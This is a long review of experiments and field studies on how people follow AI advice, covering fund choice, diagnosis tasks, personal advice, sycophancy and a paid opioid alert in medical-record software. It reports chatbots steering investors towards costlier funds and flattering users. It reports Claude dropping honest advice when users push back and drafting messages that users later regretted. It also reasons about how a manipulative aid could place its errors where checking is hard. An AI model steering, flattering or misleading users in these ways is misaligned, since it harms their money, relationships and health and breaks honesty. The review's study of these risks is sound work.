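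This is a weak explanation. GPT-5 mini was rating text it had largely written itself, and it might favour its own style, although Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings. The score is also a poor guide to what made a message persuasive. Investors knew whether they were talking to an AI, so some of the advantage may have come from the label, for instance if people assume that software is good with numbers. The experiment did not show people identical messages under different labels, so it cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the message.

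### How small fees become large losses

Misled investors lost pennies in the experiment, but the same mistake in a real savings plan can be expensive. The experiment charged the management fee once, at the end, while real funds charge it every year, and money paid in fees in the first year can't earn returns in later years.

Suppose someone puts £10,000 into an index fund for 30 years and the index grows by 5% a year. One provider charges 0.2% a year and the other 1%, so the money grows by 4.8% or 4% a year. After one year the difference is £80, which most people would barely notice. But that £80 would have grown to about £310 by the end, and the higher fee adds a further loss every year. After 30 years the cheaper fund holds about £40,800 and the more expensive one about £32,400, a difference of £8,400, or roughly a fifth of the cheaper fund's total.

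The stakes seem low to the saver, who sees a gap of 0.8 percentage points on a form, but the amount at stake is closer to the price of a used car. The saver may also never notice the difference, because the account statement shows only the chosen fund, which has more than tripled. Even in the experiment, people rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it had steered them towards the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

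If a chatbot moved an extra 29.3% of 1,000 such savers into the more expensive fund, and none of them ever switched, they would together lose about £2.5 million. People might check more carefully with thousands of pounds at stake than with 6p, so the effect may be smaller than in the experiment. But a saver who thinks the fee is trivial has little more reason to check than the participants did.

Advice can be just as costly when nobody is paying for it. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that someone who invests £100,000 on the advice of general-purpose AI could end up as much as £42,000 worse off after 20 years. Most of the models were too cautious, recommending safer portfolios than professional advisers did with little reduction in long-term volatility. However, the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage.

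### Distrust as a defence

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 participants to test whether people who dislike AI take less notice of its advice. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?* that participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

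People moved towards the AI's advice about as much as towards the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but when they got AI advice, it influenced them no less than it influenced others. Musso and Kappes suggest that people often dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice seems sensible.

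An earlier report on this line of research, Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), found slightly more evidence that distrust of an adviser reduces its influence. In two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, participants moved on average 43% of the way from their first figure to the adviser's. AI and human advice again had similar effects overall, but people with a strong preference for one kind of adviser gave its advice slightly more weight.

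These experiments measured how far the advice moved people, not whether it was good, so they can't show how distrustful people respond to rigged advice. They do suggest that a general dislike of AI is a poor way to screen out bad advice. Even if it did lead people to discount what an AI told them, they would discount good and bad advice alike, and in the index-fund experiment small investors would have lost a great deal of useful help.

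Other evidence suggests that the source of advice sometimes matters. In a London School of Economics dissertation with 384 participants, Roberts found that people gave more weight to investment advice labelled as human, but only when it told them to invest less. A meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making.

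Trust does not guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the three groups, possibly because a donation depends largely on what the giver cares about, which people can judge for themselves. The fund choice depended on a calculation that many investors did not do, which left more room for an adviser to supply the answer.

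Surveys also show that what people think of AI advice is only loosely connected to what they do with it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* describes a survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of 18-to-40-year-olds who invest or are considering it. Of those surveyed, 73% acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate information, but 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on what it told them. And 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, which may make checking it seem less necessary.

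## Experiments that raise the stakes or the difficulty of a task

Misled investors lost only pennies in the index-fund experiment, and people with more to lose might behave differently. Psychologists have two conflicting predictions, one of which is that people check more when the stakes are higher. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith reported in 1996 that people withhold doubtful answers more often as the penalty for an error rises. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations from a machine when they were accountable for accuracy.

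The other prediction is that people hand the decision over to the aid. Following it lets them share the blame if things go wrong, which becomes more attractive as the consequences get worse. Lior Gazit, Ofer Arazy and Uri Hertz surveyed business managers in 2023 and found that the pressure of responsibility could override logical reasoning about AI advice, although they relied on the managers' own accounts of their behaviour.

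If people check an AI's advice more as the stakes rise, they are best protected in the decisions where manipulation would harm them most, but if they defer more instead, a manipulator has the most influence over those same decisions.

### Graver diagnoses and slower decisions

Johnson asked people to diagnose a bone disease in cartoon creatures with advice from an AI. One group read about a life-threatening disease and a bigger bonus. Johnson expected this group to check more, and therefore to diagnose more accurately, follow wrong advice less, take longer and trust the AI less. The group took longer, but the other three predictions did not come true.

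The 52 participants each diagnosed 40 invented X-rays twice, first alone and then with the AI's suggestions. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list, and participants could keep the tutorial open, so they had some way to check the AI's suggestions. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40. When they had its suggestions, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it went along with the AI's mistakes more often. The median trust rating for the AI was the same in both groups.

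The bonus rules make it more surprising that the raised-stakes group copied more of the AI's mistakes, because that group had more to lose by doing so. The low-stakes group lost part of its bonus below 75% accuracy and all of it at 60%. The raised-stakes group lost part of its bonus below 90% and all of it at 75%. Someone who always copied the AI would score 70%, which was enough for about two-thirds of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. Participants could have noticed how often the AI was wrong, because they first practised on 20 X-rays with the correct diagnoses shown, and the AI misdiagnosed 6 of them.

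Johnson also looked at cases in which a participant first made the right diagnosis and the AI then suggested a wrong one. In the low-stakes group, each extra standard deviation of thinking time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping the right answer (odds ratio 3.09). In the raised-stakes group, the model's estimate was 0.32 times that, or almost exactly 1, which means no relationship. Johnson describes this as people increasingly deferring to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates fit a milder reading, that extra thought stopped helping. Participants also set their own thinking time, so a long pause may just mean that they were unsure.

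The groups were small (24 and 28 people), so the result could be partly due to chance. It is also unclear which part of the treatment mattered. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so the frightening description may have made little difference, and the stricter bonus threshold may have caused most of the effect.

### Penalties for misjudging hotel reviews

An experiment on fake hotel reviews once seemed to show that people make better decisions with AI help when more is at stake. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) was titled *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* in an earlier version. The study asked people whether reviews were genuine or written to deceive, before and after showing them an AI's verdict. Its first experiment compared 40 people on fixed pay with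 45 who lost part of a bonus for every mistake. A mistake cost 80 cents out of $2 on the high-stakes reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on the low-stakes ones. The AI was wrong about half the time.

When a mistake cost 80 cents, people switched to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. When a mistake cost 10 cents, people were worse at resisting wrong advice. Accuracy was 48% or 49% in every condition, about the level of chance. Even these results gave only weak support for the word "improves" in the title.

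The current version, from 2025, has 302 participants and suggests the opposite. Each participant judged some reviews under no pressure, some with penalties for mistakes and some under time pressure. Penalties made people think for longer but did not make them more accurate. Using a statistical model, Haduong and Smith estimate that pressure reduced relative self-reliance (RSR), the rate at which people keep a right answer when the AI gives a wrong one, by about 15%. The plausible range is wide, from about 2% to 28%.

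The results depended on the type of explanation that came with the AI's verdict. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. A third group read a rationale by ChatGPT, which Haduong and Smith had asked to explain in under 50 words why the review was genuine or why it was deceptive. When the verdict was wrong, ChatGPT therefore argued for the wrong answer. RSR was lower in this group than in either of the others. This was also the only group in which penalties and time pressure each had a statistically significant effect on RSR.

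A fluent argument for a predetermined conclusion resembles the output of a manipulative aid more closely than a bare verdict does. People under pressure may be especially receptive to such an argument because it gives them a reason to stop worrying.

The two studies now largely agree. The main exception is the earlier finding that an 80-cent penalty helped people accept good advice. That finding comes from 85 people, and the reported effect size is 0.023, which is close to zero. Haduong and Smith also rejected about three-quarters of the submissions to those first experiments, mostly for inattention or for using AI to answer the survey questions, so the people who remained may have been unusually careful.

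In both studies, people had trouble telling whether the AI was right. Those judging hotel reviews were close to guessing. Those diagnosing the creatures had a list of symptoms, but Johnson suspects the images were so complex that they were unsure of their own readings. Higher stakes gave people a reason to try harder but no better way to check the AI's answers.

### When checking is easy

Higher rewards reduce over-reliance when people can check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 participants. Most participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

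On their account, over-reliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the account in words, but it can be put as a simple rule. A person will check when

**p × q × L > c**

Here p is how likely the person thinks it is that the aid is wrong, and q is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake. L is how much the person thinks they would lose from a mistake, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

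Higher stakes give people little more reason to check a recommendation if they can't recognize its mistakes. Suppose someone thinks a recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $200, and a check would catch 80% of mistakes. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.80 × $200, or $8. If it takes 15 minutes, it is worthwhile for anyone who values their time at less than $32 an hour. Raising the stakes to $2,000 makes the same check worth $80. But if the recommendation involves a contract so confusing that a check would catch only 2% of mistakes, the check is worth just $2 even at the higher stakes.

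The maze experiments varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer. When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they over-relied on it more in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, which are quicker to solve. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves fairly easily, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares.

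An explanation helped only if it was easy to use. When the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people had to follow it square by square, and they over-relied about as much as with no explanation. Another version made errors very easy to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small and exploratory, but the result suggests that people don't follow a machine when they can plainly see it is wrong.

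Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by having 114 people solve the largest mazes for $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. People over-relied on the AI less when the reward was larger. This is the clearest support for the idea that higher stakes make people check the AI's answers, but in this task a determined person can always find the right answer.

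The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for help checking the AI's suggestion. Participants chose repeatedly between higher pay with only the suggestion and lower pay with an explanation added. They gave up about 19 more credits, out of a possible 100, for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones. People seem to have a rough sense of when checking takes more effort and will accept less pay to make it easier.

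But the account is hard to refute, because without a separate measure of effort, researchers can explain most results afterwards by changing how much effort they assume was involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in the medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes may not have been hard enough. They also expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to respond differently to explanations in the largest mazes, but found no such difference.

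The account also fits poorly with the experiments on diagnosis and hotel reviews. If checking is useless, higher stakes should not change how much people rely on the aid. But in both experiments the pressure seems to have made people worse at resisting wrong advice. Perhaps it made them doubt their own judgement, or perhaps they wanted to share the blame, as Johnson suggests. Neither study measured self-doubt or the wish to share blame, so the idea that people deferred in order to hand over responsibility is still mostly a guess.

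### Harder and less certain tasks

A maze has a definite answer that already exists. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) used route and trip planning to compare diagnostic tasks, which concern facts that already exist, with prognostic tasks, which depend on what will happen. Planning a drive with several stops is complex because there are many possible orders to compare, and it is also uncertain if the best order depends on tomorrow's traffic.

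Salimzadeh and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more as tasks became more complex and uncertain, but less of this reliance was appropriate. People's trust in the AI did not change, so a company that surveyed its users' trust would have missed the shift.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) found a different pattern in groups. In *When in Doubt!*, high complexity and uncertainty led groups making decisions with an AI's help to disagree with it more often, but the groups also became less accurate. A second person may make it easier to question a recommendation, but if neither person can work out the answer, they may reject good advice along with bad.

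*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which people forecast college admissions with the help of a statistical model. Their reliance on the model depended on both the difficulty of the task and the model's uncertainty, and they were more likely to use it appropriately when its uncertainty was shown as ordered levels. An honest aid can thus help users better estimate p in the rule above, the chance that its advice is wrong, while a manipulative aid would be designed to make them underestimate it.

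In the 2026 index-fund experiment, investors resisted the chatbot more when the better fund's advantage was larger. A larger advantage increases the loss from choosing badly, but it also makes the difference between the funds easier to see. Either could explain the greater resistance, so the effects of stakes and difficulty are hard to separate.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

Most of these experiments forced people to choose. In real life, someone who can't judge an offer can often decline it, put off the decision or ask somebody else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether seeing an AI's answer makes people less willing to decline to answer.

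In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun. The researchers chose this model because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

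In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. The live AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had produced earlier. In the repeat, the share fell from 44% to 3%. Press coverage such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported this drop, the largest in the five experiments.

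The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by saying they didn't know. In the second experiment people also rated their confidence after each answer. In the third, the researchers dropped the ratings and reminded people of the payment rule at every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. (The numbering follows the paper, which counts the first two experiments as 1a and 1b.)

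| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | ±$0.10 | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | ±$0.10 | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | ±$0.10 | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, pooled accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when the AI was available. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. On roughly 18 of every 100 questions, it replaced an answer that would have been right with a wrong one. This influence is large compared with older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

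Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and overrode it more. In the third and fourth experiments, payment closed about a third of the gap in accuracy between people with and without the AI. But it hardly restored people's willingness to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people without AI say this more often, and that AI would weaken the effect. Payment had only a small effect in both groups, and the large difference between them remained.

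Under the payment rule, saying "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering made sense only if one was more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people with the AI and a payment at stake were right on 16% of questions, wrong on about 76% and said "I don't know" on 8%. On average, they would lose about 36 cents over six questions. People without the AI were right on 27% and wrong on about 32%, and would lose about 3 cents on average.

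Their confidence explains much of this. In the second experiment, when money was at stake, people with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 but were right only 17% of the time. Answering would have made sense if they really had a 73.5% chance of being right. Payment gives people a reason to weigh their doubts, so it can't do much if the AI has already removed them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was nearly always wrong. That seems too strong, since participants had no obvious way of knowing that it was so bad at film details, and most people have found chatbots useful for other questions. Relying on the AI may have been a reasonable policy that failed on an unusual set of questions. Newer models also got many of these questions right, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash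 all failed on the hardest one. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

However, that defence of the participants offers little reassurance about manipulation, because a manipulative aid also benefits from the reputation that other chatbots have earned, and its users have no obvious way to tell that it is different.

Other research from 2026 supports this. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, in which people tended to take ChatGPT's output at face value even when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave, who secretly controlled whether the AI was right, call this "cognitive surrender". According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure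 eliminated this effect.

A manipulator may benefit as much from people who stop answering "I don't know" as from people who change their answers. A shopper who can't tell which of two warranties is better may buy neither. If a chatbot confidently recommends one, the seller gains a sale without having to change the shopper's existing opinion.

### Errors that someone chooses

Almost all the aids in these experiments had no sponsor and made honest errors that benefited nobody. Some of the findings should still apply to manipulative aids, because people who can't tell that advice is wrong can't tell whether the error is deliberate. A hotel review or an insurance policy is also just as hard to check whatever the adviser's motives.

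Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's mistakes evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants would not see it fail on only one kind. A manipulator would instead give bad advice mainly where checking takes a lot of effort.

An experiment that spreads an aid's errors at random would underestimate the harm a manipulator could do by placing the same number of errors where users are least likely to catch them. Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 decisions, of which 80 are easy to check and 20 are hard, and users catch 90% of the errors in the easy decisions and 10% in the hard ones. If the aid makes 10 errors at random, on average 8 will fall in the easy decisions and 2 in the hard ones, and users will miss 2.6 of them (0.8 easy and 1.8 hard). If a manipulator places all 10 errors in the hard decisions, users will miss 9 on average. The aid is right 90% of the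 time in both cases, but the manipulator's version does about three and a half times as much harm, assuming that each missed error is equally harmful.

The targeted errors would also be harder to discover afterwards. Users who checked a few easy recommendations would find them all correct and might reasonably conclude that the aid was reliable. A reviewer who tested it mostly on questions with obvious answers would make the same mistake.

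A manipulator can influence the other parts of the rule too. It can lower p, the user's estimate of the chance of error, by giving excellent advice at first. Johnson made the AI's first six suggestions correct for every participant to limit the effect of first impressions, but a seller could do the same to create a good first impression. An aid can also slow down checking by burying a fee in a long answer, or by avoiding calculations, as the index-fund chatbot's instructions required.

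A manipulator could benefit from making a decision seem either more or less important than it is. If a bad offer is easy to check, making the decision seem trivial gives people less reason to look closely. If the offer is hard to check, making the decision seem grave and urgent might work better, since pressure weakened people's resistance to wrong advice in the experiments with diagnoses and hotel reviews. This is conjecture, because no experiment covered here tested an aid that changed the perceived stakes to manipulate people.

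Some of the protection seen in the laboratory would probably disappear if the AI were manipulative. The maze explanations exposed the AI's mistakes by showing a path running through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed these explanations to be accurate, and a manipulator would have no reason to reveal its errors this way. The rationales that ChatGPT wrote for the hotel reviews are a better guide to the effects of manipulation, and reading them made people worse at resisting wrong advice.

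On the other hand, people outside the laboratory have defences that the experiments mostly removed. Someone about to sign a mortgage can wait a week, call another bank or ask a relative who has bought a house. The largest bonus in any of these experiments was £4.50, which gave participants little reason to take such steps. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, and they say it is unknown whether larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation would have more effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where a wrong decision has serious consequences. Whether people use these defences probably depends on whether the advice makes them hesitate, and in the film experiments the AI's answers seem to have made participants less hesitant.

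## Personal advice that people follow in daily life

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job can still wait a week or talk to a friend before acting. Asking chatbots for advice on personal decisions is now common. Of 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 45% did so at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The best evidence on how often people act on the answers comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

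### The AI Security Institute's trial

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about their situation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants discussed a problem of their own in eight versions and a hobby in the ninth. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

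Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about a hobby. GPT-4o also made plenty of suggestions in the hobby conversations, and hobby suggestions are often easy to try.

The eight versions of the chatbot differed in three ways: whether the safety prompt was detailed or minimal, whether the chatbot was told to give concrete or general advice, and whether it had personal details such as the participant's age, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. Only the personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points.

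People followed advice on health most often (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%), though only the gap between health and careers was statistically reliable. These rates come from a separate analysis of 1,698 people and are not directly comparable with the overall figure. The rate for careers may be lower because career advice can take longer than three weeks to act on.

The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with chatting about a hobby. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt more helped by it than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. At follow-up, participants whose chatbot had their personal details reported slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't, but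 no higher than the hobby group.

### High-stakes advice and serious problems

The high rate would matter little if people followed only trivial suggestions, so Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the most important piece of advice in each conversation and grade it on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Weight in the stakes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 0: minor, such as a small purchase | 3: life-altering, such as a divorce | 0.66 |
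| Reversibility | 0: easy to undo, such as a message | 3: irreversible, such as some medical decisions | 0.65 |
| Time needed | 0: up to five minutes | 4: eight hours or more | 0.38 |

They combined the grades using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between conversations. Consequence and reversibility make up most of the score, which fits the usual meaning of stakes. The time needed is more a measure of effort. People tend to put off advice that takes a long time, so including it should, if anything, make people seem less likely to follow high-scoring advice.

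People were not reliably less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, and more than 60% followed advice that GPT-4o graded as high-stakes or very high-stakes. The estimated slope was −0.08 log-odds per one-point rise in the stakes score (95% interval −0.17 to 0.01). If the slope were −0.17, a one-point rise would lower the chance of following the advice from 76% to about 72%.

The researchers also scored how serious each problem was, combining the participant's own rating with one by GPT-4o. People followed advice most often on moderately serious problems, but 62% still followed it on the most serious ones. The seriousness of a problem was only weakly correlated with the stakes of the advice (r = 0.18). For example, someone with a frightening symptom might be told only to write down when it occurs.

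Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the stakes, but the evidence for this is limited. Most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, and the researchers left seven people in the "very high" category out of their chart because there were too few to plot reliably. They also could not assign the stakes at random, so people who received drastic advice may have asked for it or may already have been keen to change their lives. Even if people do follow high-stakes advice as often as low-stakes advice, this is a mistake only if the high-stakes advice is worse.

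Most of the advice in this trial was sound. A separate model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, checked every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and found that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. The professionals often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, so the exact rate is uncertain.

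The trial shows how readily people act on a chatbot's advice, and a manipulator could exploit that readiness. Nobody was trying to steer the participants, though, and the trial does not show that GPT-4o manipulated anyone.

The 75.6% probably also overstates how far the chatbot changed what people did. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would count as following the chatbot's advice if it agreed with the plan. Participants may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may be more persuasive, more careful or both.

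### Repeated use and personal details

Many people consult the same chatbot day after day, and it may store what they said. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's received no information about the user.

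After the first conversation, people who used the two personalised chatbots said they were less inclined to take the advice than people in the control group were. This seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive when it appears to know a lot about a new user. But on the first day the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so its instructions to personalise replies may have put people off instead.

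Repeated use had a more consistent effect than personalisation. Over the five days, people in every group became more inclined to take the advice, felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent. In a final task about unusual uses for a household item, personalisation did not make people accept more impossible suggestions. This is only mildly reassuring, because impossible suggestions of that kind are much easier to spot than bad advice about a marriage.

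After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations caused this. If they did, heavy users may lose some protection against bad advice, because they will be less likely to mention it to someone who would object.

### Flattering advice

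Chatbots often agree with users or praise them more than they should, which researchers call sycophancy. In the AI Security Institute's trial, overall sycophancy had no clear link to whether people followed the advice, but an exploratory analysis found that people followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. To limit distress, the researchers asked for relatively low-stakes conflicts,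 according to the 2025 preprint.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. A sycophantic reply had much the same effect whether it sounded warm or machine-like, and whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. Telling people that advice comes from an AI therefore seems to do little to protect them against flattery.

In these two experiments, the other reply said the participant was in the wrong, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect criticism as well as flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person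 more or consider that person's perspective less.

A longer study of 1,364 people did find effects. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, many about questionable plans such as neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot intended more strongly to follow its advice than users of the neutral one. They were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). However, they did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

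People seem to like being flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the other participants to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Flattery usually pushes people towards something they already want, so it differs from the steering in the book and index-fund experiments. It can still be manipulative if it weakens a person's reasoning, and the company behind the chatbot benefits when the user keeps using it.

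AI advice may also change people's behavior very little. In the donation experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ChatGPT affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model how to divide the £97 prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged only £36.70, about the same as human advisers suggested. The model seems to have adapted to the participants more than they adapted to it, which may be why their donations did not change. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A manipulator could therefore use flattery to avoid suspicion before recommending something the user would otherwise question.

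### Signs of harm in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a million conversations with its chatbot from March and April 2026, of which about 6% sought personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, so arguing with honest advice may lead the chatbot to abandon it. Training can reduce sycophancy. In tests built from conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

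Some of the questions were about high-stakes matters such as medication doses, infant care and immigration. Anthropic also found people who said they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. These users can't easily get a second opinion, even if they doubt the AI's advice.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere also looked for evidence that Claude distorted what people believed or did. They used Claude models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for such distortion. In some of these, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" after hearing only one side of the story, or wrote every message in a courtship.

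Signs of actual harm were much rarer. The user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). At the second rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 18,000 cases daily.

Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a decision never go back and tell the chatbot. But grader errors could make the measured rates too high. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000 as a regretted action, false alarms would make up more than half of the measured 0.018%.

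User ratings are a poor way to find these cases. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because the user still held it. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or made value judgements against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret. Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether new models, different users or greater willingness to confide in a chatbot caused the increase.

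Many of the regretted actions were texts that Claude had drafted and people had sent to partners, former partners and relatives. The senders later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had been blocked or rejected, or had made a quarrel worse. The grading instructions in the AI Security Institute's trial listed messages as easily reversible, so advice to send one of these texts could have counted as low-stakes.

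## Paid-for opioid alerts and doctors who follow wrong advice

A doctor who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad, because the harm falls on the patient and can take months to appear, whereas someone who sends a text drafted by a chatbot can at least see how the other person reacts. Drug companies also have a lot to gain from small changes in what doctors prescribe. In one criminal case, a drug maker paid to have patient-record software steer doctors towards opioids.

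### A drug maker's alert in patient records

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company founded in 2005, gave doctors free record-keeping software and made money from advertisers and drug companies. About 30,000 practices used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). It included clinical decision support, which are messages that suggest a test, a question or a treatment based on the patient's record.

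In March 2016 Practice Fusion signed a contract to build a pain alert for a maker of extended-release opioids, which are strong, highly addictive painkillers released slowly into the blood. The drug maker's leading product was labeled only for patients with severe, constant pain that other treatments could not control. The contract was worth $959,700, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), a court document that Practice Fusion accepted as true. The document calls the drug maker "Pharma Co. X", but Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, later admitted its part.

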